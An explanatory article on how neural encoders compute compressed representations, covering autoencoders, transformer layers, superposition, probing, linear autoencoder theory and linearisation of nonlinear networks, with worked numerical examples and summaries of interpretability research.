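# How encoders compute compressed representations in autoencoders and transformers

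## What is an encoder, and what would count as explaining one?

An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an input, such as an image, a sentence or a stretch of speech, into a set of numbers, called the code, for later parts of the network to use. A decoder turns the code back into something like the input, or into another kind of output, such as a translation. The whole network is a long calculation with adjustable constants, called weights, which training tunes on examples until the outputs score well. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The results are called the layer's activations.

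Engineers choose an encoder's layers and training goal, but training determines the weights. So even the people who built the encoder do not know in advance what its code will contain or how the layers will compute it.

### A small image autoencoder

An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their own input. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) credits the idea to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986. Take a grey picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, which makes a list x of 784 numbers. A small encoder might have two layers:

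h = max(0, W₁x + b₁), a list of 100 numbers

z = W₂h + b₂, a list of 30 numbers

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and the max replaces every negative number with zero (this function is called ReLU). The code is z. The decoder turns its 30 numbers into 100 and then into 784, which form the reconstructed picture x̂. Training lowers the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over many pictures.

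The 30-number layer is called the bottleneck because it is narrower than the input and all information must pass through it. Without this or some other restriction, the network could copy the pixels straight through, and the code would be no more useful than the picture. The bottleneck forces the encoder to use what digits have in common. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* remarks that people can learn to write a 7 without knowing the grey value of every pixel.

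A variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds a different restriction. Its encoder outputs the mean and variance of a probability distribution over codes, as *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023) describes, instead of the single code an ordinary autoencoder produces. For a 30-number code, it outputs 30 means and 30 variances, and the decoder receives a random draw from the distribution. A second term in the training goal penalises differences between this distribution and a fixed one called the prior, which is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The randomness limits how much information the code can carry. If the draws scatter by 0.5 around their mean, two pictures whose means are 0.1 apart give the decoder nearly the same range of codes.

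### One layer of a transformer encoder

Most current text, image and speech systems use transformer encoders, which have a different shape. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system with an encoder half and a decoder half. A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are word pieces in text, small patches in images and short slices of sound in speech. The original network looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each token and adds a pattern that marks the token's position. Every layer then takes in and puts out one 512-number vector per token. The original encoder has six layers, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives six or twelve as typical.

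A layer starts with attention. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. For a given token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, including itself, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, which keeps the scores from growing with the width. A softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The layer uses these weights to average all the values. Suppose that in "the river bank" the scores for "bank" are 0 with "the", 2 with "river" and 1 with itself. The weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so about two thirds of the average comes from the value of "river".

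The original encoder runs eight such calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Each head has its own matrices and works with vectors of 64 numbers. The layer joins the eight results into 512 numbers and multiplies them by one more matrix. Every token in an encoder can draw on every other token, earlier or later. The decoder blocks later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity.

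After attention, the layer adds the attention result to the vector it started from, a step called residual addition. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and stretches and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. Before the stretch and shift, the vectors (1, 3, 5, 7) and (2, 6, 10, 14) both become roughly (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), because dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in overall scale.

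The feed-forward block then processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. The block has the same form as the two encoder layers above, W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂, and widens the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 before narrowing it to 512 again. A second residual addition and normalisation finish the layer.

Every block adds its output to a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that, leaving normalisation aside, the stream after any layer equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks so far. Researchers can therefore split a deep calculation into a sum of contributions, though this works better for some encoders than others. Early transformers normalise after each block and modern ones before it, as Ferrando,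 Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The sum is exact in modern transformers. In early ones, each normalisation rescales everything accumulated up to that point, so the contributions add up only if the analyst holds the scales fixed at the values they took for the input being analysed.

### Three meanings of "compressed"

People say that encoders compress, and they mean at least three different things by it.

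The simplest form of compression is to use fewer dimensions, which makes the code a shorter list of numbers than the input, 30 instead of 784 in the digit example. A transformer can also reduce the number of vectors by merging those of a whole sentence into one (pooling). A code can also take fewer bits at a given precision, which is what compression means for a computer file.

At 8 bits per pixel, the grey digit takes 6,272 bits, and its code, stored as 30 ordinary 32-bit numbers, takes 960. But if the picture is pure black and white, it takes only 784 bits, so the code occupies more memory than the picture even though it has 26 times fewer numbers.

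Marron (2025), in *A Synthetic Pseudo-Autoencoder Invites Examination of Tacit Assumptions in Neural Network Design*, pushed this to the extreme with a network built by hand. Its bottleneck is a single number, yet it recovers several whole numbers exactly, because the encoder places their binary digits next to each other. For the inputs 3, 2 and 3, or 011, 010 and 011 in binary, the encoder multiplies them by 1, 8 and 64 and adds the results to get 211, or 011010011. To recover the middle number, the decoder makes one copy with the last three binary digits wiped (208) and another with the last six wiped (192), subtracts the second from the first, and divides the remaining 16 by 8. It wipes digits by adding a huge constant and subtracting it again, which removes the small digits because the computer's precision is limited. The single number takes no fewer bits than the inputs. The example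 also shows that a claim about bits has to state a precision or a noise level, since one number with unlimited precision can hold any picture.

The transformer encoder in Vaswani and colleagues' English–German system has a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, so identifying one takes a little over 15 bits. The first step replaces each token with 512 numbers, which at 32 bits each take 16,384 bits, about a thousand times as much storage. The layers then keep both the width and the number of vectors constant. Some parts of a layer are narrower, such as the 64-number heads, but they are not bottlenecks in the strict sense, because the residual addition carries the old vector around them. Layer normalisation discards each vector's mean and overall size, but these are only 2 of its 512 degrees of freedom.

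So an encoder's architecture alone does not determine whether it compresses. An encoder that keeps all its token vectors distinct may compress in none of the three senses. One that averages its final vectors produces fewer vectors of the same width. One that averages them, projects the average down to 128 numbers and rounds each to 8 bits compresses in all three senses. Even when the nominal sizes stay the same, the vectors may occupy only a small part of their 512-dimensional space, or different sentences may get nearly identical representations. Detecting this requires measurements on the trained encoder.

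### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in a layer's activations. If a closed loop in a picture shifts the 30-number code in a fixed direction, then "has a loop" is a candidate feature, and the code's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present.

The direction need not line up with any single number in the code. In the small autoencoder, one could apply any rotation to the code and build the reverse rotation into the decoder's first weights. This would change the individual code numbers but leave every reconstruction the same. Ferrando and colleagues give the general form of this argument and its limit. Where a function like ReLU acts on each number separately, as it does on the 100 numbers of h, the numbers generally can't be rotated without changing the network's output, so single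 numbers are more likely to mean something on their own.

A layer may also hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, three features can be represented in a plane as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. If only one feature is present, projecting onto its own arrow gives 1 and projecting onto the other two gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. If two features are present at once, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well when features are rare enough that few of them occur together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Single neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things, as superposition would cause them to, but the same mixing can arise when a layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

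The word "feature" has no settled meaning. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find no satisfying formal definition in use. Barez and colleagues count a structure in the activations as a feature only if it both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour associated with that concept. By that definition, a direction that only correlates with loops is not yet a feature.

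### The Jacobian and its singular values

To say how a code depends on the input, one can nudge each input number and record what happens to each code number. The Jacobian is the matrix of these derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. Consider an encoder small enough to do by hand, with two inputs and two outputs:

z₁ = max(0, 3x₁)

z₂ = max(0, 4x₁ + 5x₂)

At the input (1, 1) both outputs are positive, so the max leaves them unchanged, and the Jacobian has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Changing the input by (0.01, 0.01) moves the code by (0.03, 0.09), about 6.7 times as far. Changing it by (0.01, −0.01) moves the code by (0.03, −0.01), about 2.2 times as far. The two input changes are at right angles, and so are the resulting changes in the code.

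The singular value decomposition, or SVD, finds such pairs for any matrix. It factors the matrix into a set of perpendicular input directions, a set of perpendicular output directions, and a gain for each pair, called the singular value. In symbols, J = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and Σ holds the gains. Here the gains are √45 and √5, and a nudge along (1, 1) moves the code as far as any nudge of that size can.

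At the input (−1, 1), however, 3x₁ is negative, so z₁ is zero and the Jacobian has the rows (0, 0) and (4, 5). One gain is √41, about 6.4. The other is exactly 0, along the direction (5, −4), so changing the input by (0.05, −0.04) leaves the code unchanged. The code still has two numbers, but near this input it responds to only one direction. A tiny but nonzero gain has a similar effect once the code is rounded or noisy, which ties the gains to compression in bits.

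The same counting applies to the larger digit encoder. Its Jacobian is 30 by 784, so there are at least 754 independent ways to alter a picture slightly without changing the code, to first order. The Jacobian describes small changes around one input, and for a nonlinear encoder it differs from input to input. Some methods go further and replace the whole encoder, for a single input, with one matrix.

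### Three kinds of claim

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers on the circuits inside image networks. Olah wanted to distinguish that work from saliency methods, which highlight the input pixels that matter most to an output.

People now apply the label to almost any study of a model's internals. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a stricter definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, under which an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities within it, trace a causal chain step by step and make testable predictions. Much of what researchers publish about encoders meets only some of these criteria, so it helps to sort results by the kind of claim being made.

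**What someone can read from the code.** One such claim is that the code reveals which digit a picture shows. The usual evidence is a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations. The researcher freezes the encoder, collects codes for labelled pictures, trains the classifier to predict the labels and tests it on new pictures. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks how to interpret a score of, say, 87.8. The score means very little until it is compared with the score from always guessing the most common label, and with the same probe's score on an encoder with random weights, since even random features carry a lot of information. Another check is a control task, in which the researcher shuffles the labels so that the probe can succeed only by memorising. If a probe scores 88% on the real labels and 80% on shuffled ones, this suggests that its accuracy reflects its own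 ability to memorise more than the information in the code.

Researchers disagree about how powerful the probe should be. Some want the strongest classifier available, because it gives the best estimate of the information present. But if no two pictures share a code, the code determines the picture, and a strong enough classifier could extract anything the picture shows, whether or not the encoder made it easier to extract. It is more useful to show that a simple probe, typically a linear one, can read the property. If a probe fails, the property may still be present, because the probe may have been too weak to read it.

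Explaining how the weights compute the code means tracing the computation from the input through particular weights to the code. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. A good proposal predicts activations on new inputs and explains odd failures. A harder test is to write a replacement for the part by hand and see whether the network still works. Sharkey and colleagues think the field has mostly described activations and paid little attention to how weights produce them.

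**What changes when someone alters a part.** One such intervention is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, and observes how the output changes. With the digit autoencoder, one might copy a single number of h from a picture of an 8 into the run for a 3, and see whether the open curves of the reconstructed 3 close into loops. Researchers can also remove a part to test whether it is necessary for the behaviour, or hold everything else at reference values to test whether the part is sufficient. Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs, so if both digits have thick strokes, the experiment can't show where the network stores thickness. A copied activation can also put the network in a state that no real input would produce. A large effect shows that a part matters, but doesn't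 show what it computes.

A successful probe supports only the claim about reading. It cannot support a claim about the weights, because a probe uses only codes and labels, so two encoders that compute identical codes in entirely different ways would give identical probes. Nor can it support a claim about interventions. Suppose a later part of the network reads only z₁ in the two-number encoder above. A probe on z₂ could predict with perfect accuracy whether 4x₁ + 5x₂ exceeds 10, yet changing z₂ would never change the output. Belinkov attributes the problem to the procedure, because the probe is trained separately from the original network and nothing connects the probe's success to the network's task. He describes experiments with training data in which a property was useless for the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it.

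One remedy is to use the probe to edit the network's activations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe has a single direction w, and subtracting the activation's projection onto w erases the information the probe found. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on the edited activation, a procedure known as amnesic probing. A drop in performance is evidence that the network was using the information, provided the erasure did not damage anything else. Barez and colleagues point out that the test is inconclusive if performance holds, because the network may carry a second copy of the information elsewhere.

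## What does an encoder learn when the answer can be worked out exactly?

Researchers usually have to train an encoder and then measure what it learned, but a few encoders are simple enough to work this out on paper. The simplest is an autoencoder with no nonlinear functions. The encoder multiplies the input x by a matrix B to get the code z = Bx, and the decoder multiplies the code by a matrix A to get the reconstruction.

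### The best linear code

Suppose each picture has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each recorded as a difference from its average brightness. Each pixel has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so a bright left pixel usually comes with a bright right one. The covariance matrix has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). The matrix scales these two vectors without turning them, so they are its eigenvectors, and the scale factors 9 and 1 are its eigenvalues. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue is also the variance of the data along its eigenvector. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes data by its coordinates along these eigenvectors, starting with the one with the largest variance.

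When the code is a single number, a fixed linear decoder A can only output multiples of one vector, so every reconstruction lies on one line. The best reconstruction of a picture is the nearest point on that line, which is the picture's perpendicular projection. The encoder that computes the code for that point is the pseudoinverse of A, (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, which is the matrix that comes closest to undoing A.

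That leaves the choice of line. By Pythagoras, the average squared error is the total variance, 10, minus the variance along the line. For a line at angle θ, the variance is 5 + 4 sin 2θ, which peaks at 9 when θ is 45 degrees. So the best encoder computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and the decoder sets both pixels to their average. For example, the picture (4, 2) is reconstructed as (3, 3). This code keeps 90% of the variance, while storing only the left pixel would keep 82%, even with the best possible decoder.

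Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved the general version. The best code with p numbers projects the input onto the subspace spanned by the p eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and its error is the sum of the eigenvalues left out. They also showed that the error has no local minima worse than the best solution. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle point, from which some small change to the weights lowers the error. In the two-pixel example, the code (x₁ − x₂)/√2 is a saddle point. It keeps 1 unit of variance and loses 9, and rotating its direction slightly either way lowers the error.

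With 784 pixels, a 30-number code and no two eigenvalues equal, there are about 10⁵⁴ ways to pick 30 eigenvectors, and all but one of them give saddles. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that linear networks of any depth also have no bad local minima. But the deeper networks have some saddles where neither the slope nor the curvature of the error shows a way down.

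### One subspace, many encoders

The theorem fixes the product AB, which turns pictures into reconstructions, but it doesn't fix A and B separately. For any invertible matrix C, the encoder C⁻¹B and the decoder AC have the same product, because C and C⁻¹ cancel. If one optimal two-number code holds the principal components z₁ and z₂, then a code holding z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ is also optimal, because the decoder can recover z₁ and z₂ by taking half the sum and half the difference of those two numbers.

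Baldi and Hornik expected ordinary training to end with a C that looks "random". They thought this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection to PCA, and why the work in those simulations seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units. The individual numbers in the code are therefore arbitrary, but this doesn't affect a linear probe, because its weights can compensate for C.

A penalty on large weights removes part of the ambiguity. In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019), Kunin, Bloom and colleagues studied the effect of adding λ times the sum of all squared weights to the error. Tripling the encoder and dividing the decoder by three then changes the total being minimized, and at the optimum the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. The penalty also removes low-variance components. With λ = 2, the two-pixel autoencoder would return 7/9 of the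 component with variance 9 and nothing of the component with variance 1, even if its code had room for both. But rotating the code leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so the ambiguity about rotation remains.

In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020), Bao, Lucas and colleagues removed the rotations by giving each code number a different penalty. Suppose the two code numbers have penalties of 0.1 and 0.5. If the lightly penalised number holds the variance-9 component and the other holds the variance-1 component, the total loss is about 0.95. Swapping the components raises it to 1.16. In general, the best solution puts the principal components into the code in order, one per number, with only their signs left free. Nested dropout gets the same order by cutting off the end of the code at a random point during training, so the first numbers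 have to be useful without the later ones.

The title includes "eventually" because training finds the subspace quickly but takes a very long time to rotate the code to the right angle within it. Bao and colleagues picture the loss as a narrow circular valley with steep sides and an almost level floor. They derive a lower bound on the ratio between the steepest and shallowest curvature at the solution. The bound is about 580 for a ten-number code whose components have variances 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and about 6,200 for a twenty-number code with variances from 20 down to 1. The reconstruction error hardly changes during this slow phase, so someone watching the loss would think that training had finished. An update rule with an explicit rotation term was much faster in their experiments, which suggests that the slowness comes from plain gradient descent rather than from the task.

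### One component at a time

Training also finds the components in order of variance, largest first. If the two-pixel autoencoder has a two-number code and tiny starting weights, the encoder and decoder weights along each principal component make each other grow at a rate proportional to that component's variance. By the time the weights for the variance-1 component have grown 2.7-fold (e¹), those for the variance-9 component have grown about 8,100-fold (e⁹). The error therefore falls from 10 to 1, stays there until the weights for the second component have grown large enough, and then falls to 0.

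Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, found the same staircase in autoencoders that apply a nonlinear function to each hidden number. They derived equations for the error throughout training, in the limit of very many inputs. The derivation uses heuristic methods from statistical physics, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that it is exact. In a test with 1,000 inputs and three hidden neurons, simulations followed the predicted curve closely. Each plateau matched the error of PCA with a certain number of components, and the error dropped each time the network learned another component. The plateaus are easy to see only when the leading eigenvalues are well separated.

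In the linear case, these heights match the saddle points in Baldi and Hornik's theorem. Baldi added in a conference paper that saddles with lower error are harder to escape, because fewer directions lead down from them.

The nonlinear encoder ends up with linear components because the decoder in this network is still a single matrix. With K hidden neurons, the decoder can only produce reconstructions in a K-dimensional subspace, so no encoder can do better than projecting onto the best such subspace. The nonlinear function only makes that projection harder to achieve, and training reduces its effect. Refinetti and Goldt observed this with an S-shaped activation function, which is nearly straight around zero. First the weights lined up with the principal components. Then the encoder's weights shrank, which kept the hidden values in the straight part of the curve, and the decoder's weights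 grew to compensate. The encoder's weights shrink so slowly that training has to run about 64 times as long for them to halve.

This explains two failures. When the encoder and decoder share one set of weights (tied weights), the encoder's weights can't shrink while the decoder's grow, and the S-shaped network did hardly better than chance. ReLU networks needed both untied weights and trainable constants (biases). Training made these biases large and positive, which pushed the hidden values into the range where ReLU is a straight line. Without biases, the ReLU network had roughly the same error as a PCA with half as many components.

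The equations use only the covariance of the inputs, which does not describe the edges, textures and objects in photographs. They still predicted the training curves of autoencoders with S-shaped activation functions and two, four and six hidden neurons on 10,000 greyscale photographs from CIFAR10, a standard image collection. Gaussian noise with the same covariance would therefore have produced practically the same error at every stage of training.

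### Structure that the covariance does not contain

*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) constructs artificial data in which a nonlinear encoder finds structure that PCA misses. Each input is mostly noise, plus an amount λ of one fixed direction u and an amount ν of another fixed direction v. In the main example, λ follows a bell curve, and ν is −√2 when λ is close to zero and +√2 when it is far from zero. λ therefore determines ν, but the two are uncorrelated because a λ far from zero is as often negative as positive. The model also shrinks the noise along v so that the total variance there is the same as in a direction that contains only noise. As a result, the covariance matrix shows extra variance along u but doesn't reveal v.

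The autoencoder has a single hidden unit with tied weights. It takes the dot product of the input with a weight vector w, applies an activation function and multiplies the result by w. Without the activation function, this is PCA, and w aligns with u but overlaps with v no more than a random vector would.

With a suitable activation function, w picks up both directions. At the start it has a tiny overlap with each. The extra variance along u makes that overlap grow exponentially, and once it is large enough, the dependence between λ and ν starts to push w towards v as well. Whether the push exists depends on the shape of the function. Tanh, for example, flips its sign when its input does, so the loss treats an input and its negative alike, and the effect of a link between λ² and ν cancels out. Conde Mendes and colleagues worked out which functions succeed early in training:

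| Activation function | Finds u | Finds v when ν depends on λ² | Finds v when the first link is to λ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | yes | no | no |
| Squaring | no | no | no |
| ReLU | yes | yes | can fail |
| Tanh | yes | can fail | yes |
| ELU, Swish, GELU (smooth relatives of ReLU) and sigmoid | yes | yes | yes |

"Finds" here means an overlap clearly above chance. The positive entries assume a particular length of w. For the main example, simulations with 2,000 inputs, averaged over 30 runs, agreed with the theory.

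The linear autoencoder nevertheless had the lower error on new data. This was inevitable because, with one hidden unit, every reconstruction lies on the line along w, and the linear autoencoder reconstructs each input as the nearest point on that line. Conde Mendes and colleagues then used the learned w to predict a label that depended on which side of zero an input fell along v. The linear encoder scored at chance, and the successful nonlinear ones did much better. Even among the nonlinear encoders, ReLU predicted the label better than ELU given enough training data, despite having a higher test loss.

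They chose a label that depends on the hidden direction, but a label that depended on u would probably favour the linear encoder, which needs fewer examples to find u. The tied weights may also matter, because Refinetti and Goldt's results suggest that an encoder free to shrink its weights could drift into the straight part of its activation function, and the linear solution there does not contain v.

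Still, reconstruction error is a poor measure of an encoder's usefulness. In the two-pixel example, the code that keeps 90% of the variance stores the sum of the pixels. If the data follow a bell curve, the sum carries no information about which pixel is brighter, so a classifier for that property would do no better than chance. Reconstruction error measures only lost variance, and an important property may contribute little variance. The error also gives almost no information about how the code arranges its contents, as the slow rotation in Bao and colleagues' experiments showed. A low error shows that the decoder can recover most of the input's variance from the code, but finding out whether a particular property is there in usable form requires a test for that property.

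### More features than neurons

In the cases so far, the code was too small for the data, and the best solution was to drop the weakest components. When features are rare, the code can instead keep more of them by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Computing with overlapping features is harder than storing them. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a small network to do this kind of computation and then analyzed how it worked.

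The network receives 100 numbers. Each is zero 98% of the time and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1, so about two are nonzero at once. The network has to output the ReLU of every input, which would be trivial with 100 hidden neurons, but it has only 50. It has the encoder and decoder shape of an autoencoder, though it isn't strictly one because its target differs from its input.

Trained on the usual squared error, this network computes 50 features and leaves the other 50 uncomputed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version that Braun and colleagues trained with a bypass around the hidden layer. Its loss was lower than 50 perfectly computed features could give, which they took as a sign that neurons were sharing work. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the bypass mixed the inputs into the target, and that the advantage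 disappeared without the mixing.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the bypass and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, called L⁴ loss, which favours solutions that spread the error across features. A network that gets one feature exactly right and misses another by 1 has a total squared error of 1, lower than the 1.28 of a network that misses both by 0.8. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.82, so the second network has the lower loss. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean, was 0.999 under squared error and about 0.03 under L⁴. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8 gave a similarly even result.

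The 5,000 weights in the L⁴ network's encoder fall into two clusters, one around 0.34 and a much larger one around −0.02. Treating the first cluster as 1 and the second as 0 gives each feature a binary codeword, which marks the five to seven neurons that respond to it. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a feature's input is positive, its codeword neurons become active, and ReLU sets the slightly negative values of the other neurons to zero. A negative input reverses the signs, so the codeword neurons output zero and the others output at most about 0.02.

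The decoder is almost the encoder's pseudoinverse, scaled by a constant. When the decoder and the pseudoinverse are flattened into vectors, their cosine similarity is 0.996, where 1 would mean that they are proportional. Replacing the decoder with the exact scaled pseudoinverse multiplied the loss by only 1.15.

Two further tests indicate that the network computes with these codewords. In the first, the researchers moved the activations that one feature had caused onto the codeword neurons of another feature. The decoder's largest output switched to the second feature for every pair with codewords of equal length. In the second, they rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one value for all the ones, one for all the zeros and a scale for the decoder. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the original's loss, compared with about 28 times for a network that computes half the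 features perfectly and about 56 times for a random network. The rebuild comes close to the demanding test of writing a replacement by hand.

The exact choice of codewords has little effect on the loss. Networks built from artificial codewords of five neurons each, arranged to overlap as little as possible, reached 1.12 times the original loss. Overlap matters because two features that share neurons leak into each other's outputs. The trained network limits this leakage by shrinking all its outputs, so a feature with value 1 comes out as about 0.81. The remaining 13% of the loss comes from small variations among the large weights and from details of the decoder, and the researchers can explain only part of it. For instance, neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, but the weights vary nearly as much in artificial codes where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

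Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared the two losses in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. They measured cross-talk, the amount of other features that a linear readout of one feature picks up, relative to the lowest average possible for the number of features and neurons. Codes trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum, while L⁴ codes were within 0.1% of it. But random, untrained codes came within 2%, so low cross-talk alone doesn't prove that a network has learned anything. L⁴ codes did modestly better than random ones when several features were active at once. With 200 neurons, a thresholded linear readout could still separate every feature with about eight active in an L⁴ code, compared with about six in a random code.

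That fits the finding that artificial codewords work nearly as well as learned ones. *Compressed Computation (2025)* similarly finds that, in a toy network that computes logical ANDs of its inputs, the network's binary weights improve the loss only by a constant factor over random ones. It considers such clean weights unlikely to appear outside toy models.

### The distance to real encoders

Each of these solutions depends on something a deep encoder lacks. The linear theorem holds at any depth only because multiplying matrices together gives a single matrix. Refinetti and Goldt's networks have one hidden layer and a linear decoder. With a deep nonlinear decoder, reconstructions can lie on a curved surface, and the PCA error is no longer a lower limit. Conde Mendes and colleagues' encoder has a single hidden unit. In the L⁴ network, the features were the 100 inputs, each varying independently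 of the rest, so the researchers had a complete list of features in advance, which they don't have for a trained image encoder.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an informal bulletin from the AI company's interpretability team, describes the team's attempt to explain small networks that classify handwritten digits. A network with no hidden layer is easy to understand because each pixel simply counts for or against each digit. With one hidden layer, the neurons looked "inscrutable", and the team knew of no account of how even such simple networks work.

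They tried dictionary learning on networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. This method rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of the directions corresponded to particular ways of drawing a digit, and a direction for one style of 0 also raised the network's score for 0. This suggested that the networks compare the picture with a set of templates. The team found no directions for edges, lines or loops.

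But the team could not tell whether the templates were the network's own features or just clusters of similar pictures. They had hoped the reconstruction error would stop falling at some number of directions, which would have hinted at the true number of features, but it never did. A low error required either about as many directions as there were pictures or many active directions for each picture. The team then moved on to language models, which they had expected to be harder.

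Some later work made the networks easier to analyse instead. *Weight-based Decomposition (2024)* argues for bilinear layers, which multiply two weighted sums together rather than applying a function like ReLU, because researchers can then derive the input features and their interactions directly from the weights. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability (2024)* applied this approach to handwritten digits. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models (2025)* changed the training loss and obtained weights that look like an average picture of each digit, with almost the same accuracy as ordinary training (92.49% against 92.50%). But that network has no hidden layer, the case Anthropic's team had already found easy.

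## How can a nonlinear encoder be analysed as a matrix?

Researchers can also leave a trained encoder as it is and look for a matrix that does the same calculation. A matrix is much easier to study than a network because each output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the input directions that affect the output and the gain along each. But no single matrix can match a nonlinear encoder on every input, so each way of producing one has limitations. The four main procedures are easy to confuse because the literature describes them all as linearisation.

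| Procedure | What it produces | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact map of a ReLU network | A matrix, plus a constant if the layers have biases | Exactly, for all inputs that activate the same neurons |
| Equivalent linear map | A matrix, plus a constant if the layers have biases, with gates, attention weights and normalisation scales frozen | Exactly, for one input |
| First-order approximation | The Jacobian, plus a constant | Approximately, near one input |
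| One matrix for all inputs | A regression fit or an average of Jacobians | Approximately, for inputs like those used to compute it |

### A ReLU network at one input

For a given input, each neuron in a ReLU network multiplies its weighted sum by 1 if the sum is positive and by 0 if it is negative. With these multipliers fixed, the rest of the calculation is matrix multiplication.

Suppose an encoder has two inputs, three hidden neurons and a code of one number. The first-layer weights have the rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the output weights are (1, −1, 2). For the input (2, 1), the three weighted sums are 3, 1 and −1. ReLU turns the last into zero, so the code is 3 − 1 = 2. The matrix for this input is the sum of the two active neurons' rows, each multiplied by its output weight: (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). Applied to (2, 1), it gives the same code, 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 2.

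For the input (1, 2), the sums are 3, −1 and 1, so the second neuron is off and the third is on. The code is 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The matrix is (1, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (−1, 3), and multiplying it by the input also gives 5.

The matrix (0, 2) is exact for (3, 1), (10, 4) and every other input that activates the same two neurons. Within this region the code doesn't depend on x₁, because raising x₁ raises both neurons' activations equally and their output weights cancel. When x₂ overtakes x₁, the second neuron switches off, the third switches on, and the matrix changes to (−1, 3). The code is still continuous, since both matrices give 2t for an input (t, t) on the border. The encoder is therefore piecewise linear. Inside a region, a small enough change to the input doesn't switch any neuron on or off, so the exact matrix is the Jacobian, which standard software can compute.

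With biases, the encoder is a matrix plus a constant, and both can differ from region to region. If the second neuron has a bias of 0.5, its sum at (2, 1) rises from 1 to 1.5 and the code falls from 2 to 1.5. The matrix is still (0, 2) and still gives 2, so the constant is −0.5, which is the bias multiplied by the neuron's gate and output weight. At (1, 2) the second neuron stays off and the constant is 0. Some researchers build networks, including some image denoisers, without biases so that the matrix accounts for the whole output.

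Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) describes a practical use of this analysis, on an encoder that computes a cell's position on a UMAP from the activity levels of its genes. A UMAP is a map that places similar cells close together. Biologists usually interpret it by looking for genes whose activity differs between clusters, but this doesn't show which genes the encoder used to place the cells. Because this encoder has no biases, its Jacobian at a given cell gives the exact contribution of every gene to that cell's position.

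### Freezing the gates

Transformers mostly use smoother activation functions than ReLU. GELU, for example, multiplies its input x by a gate equal to the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The gate rises gradually from 0 to 1 as x increases, reaching 0.84 at x = 1 and 0.98 at x = 2. It isn't constant over any interval, so there are no regions of inputs with a fixed matrix.

An analyst can still hold the gate at the value it had for one input. At x = 1 the gate is 0.84, and freezing it there turns GELU into multiplication by 0.84, which gives the correct output for that input, 0.84. The same method works for the other nonlinear parts of a transformer. A common form of normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is about 3.54 for the vector (3, 4). Freezing this scale turns the step into multiplication by 1/3.54.

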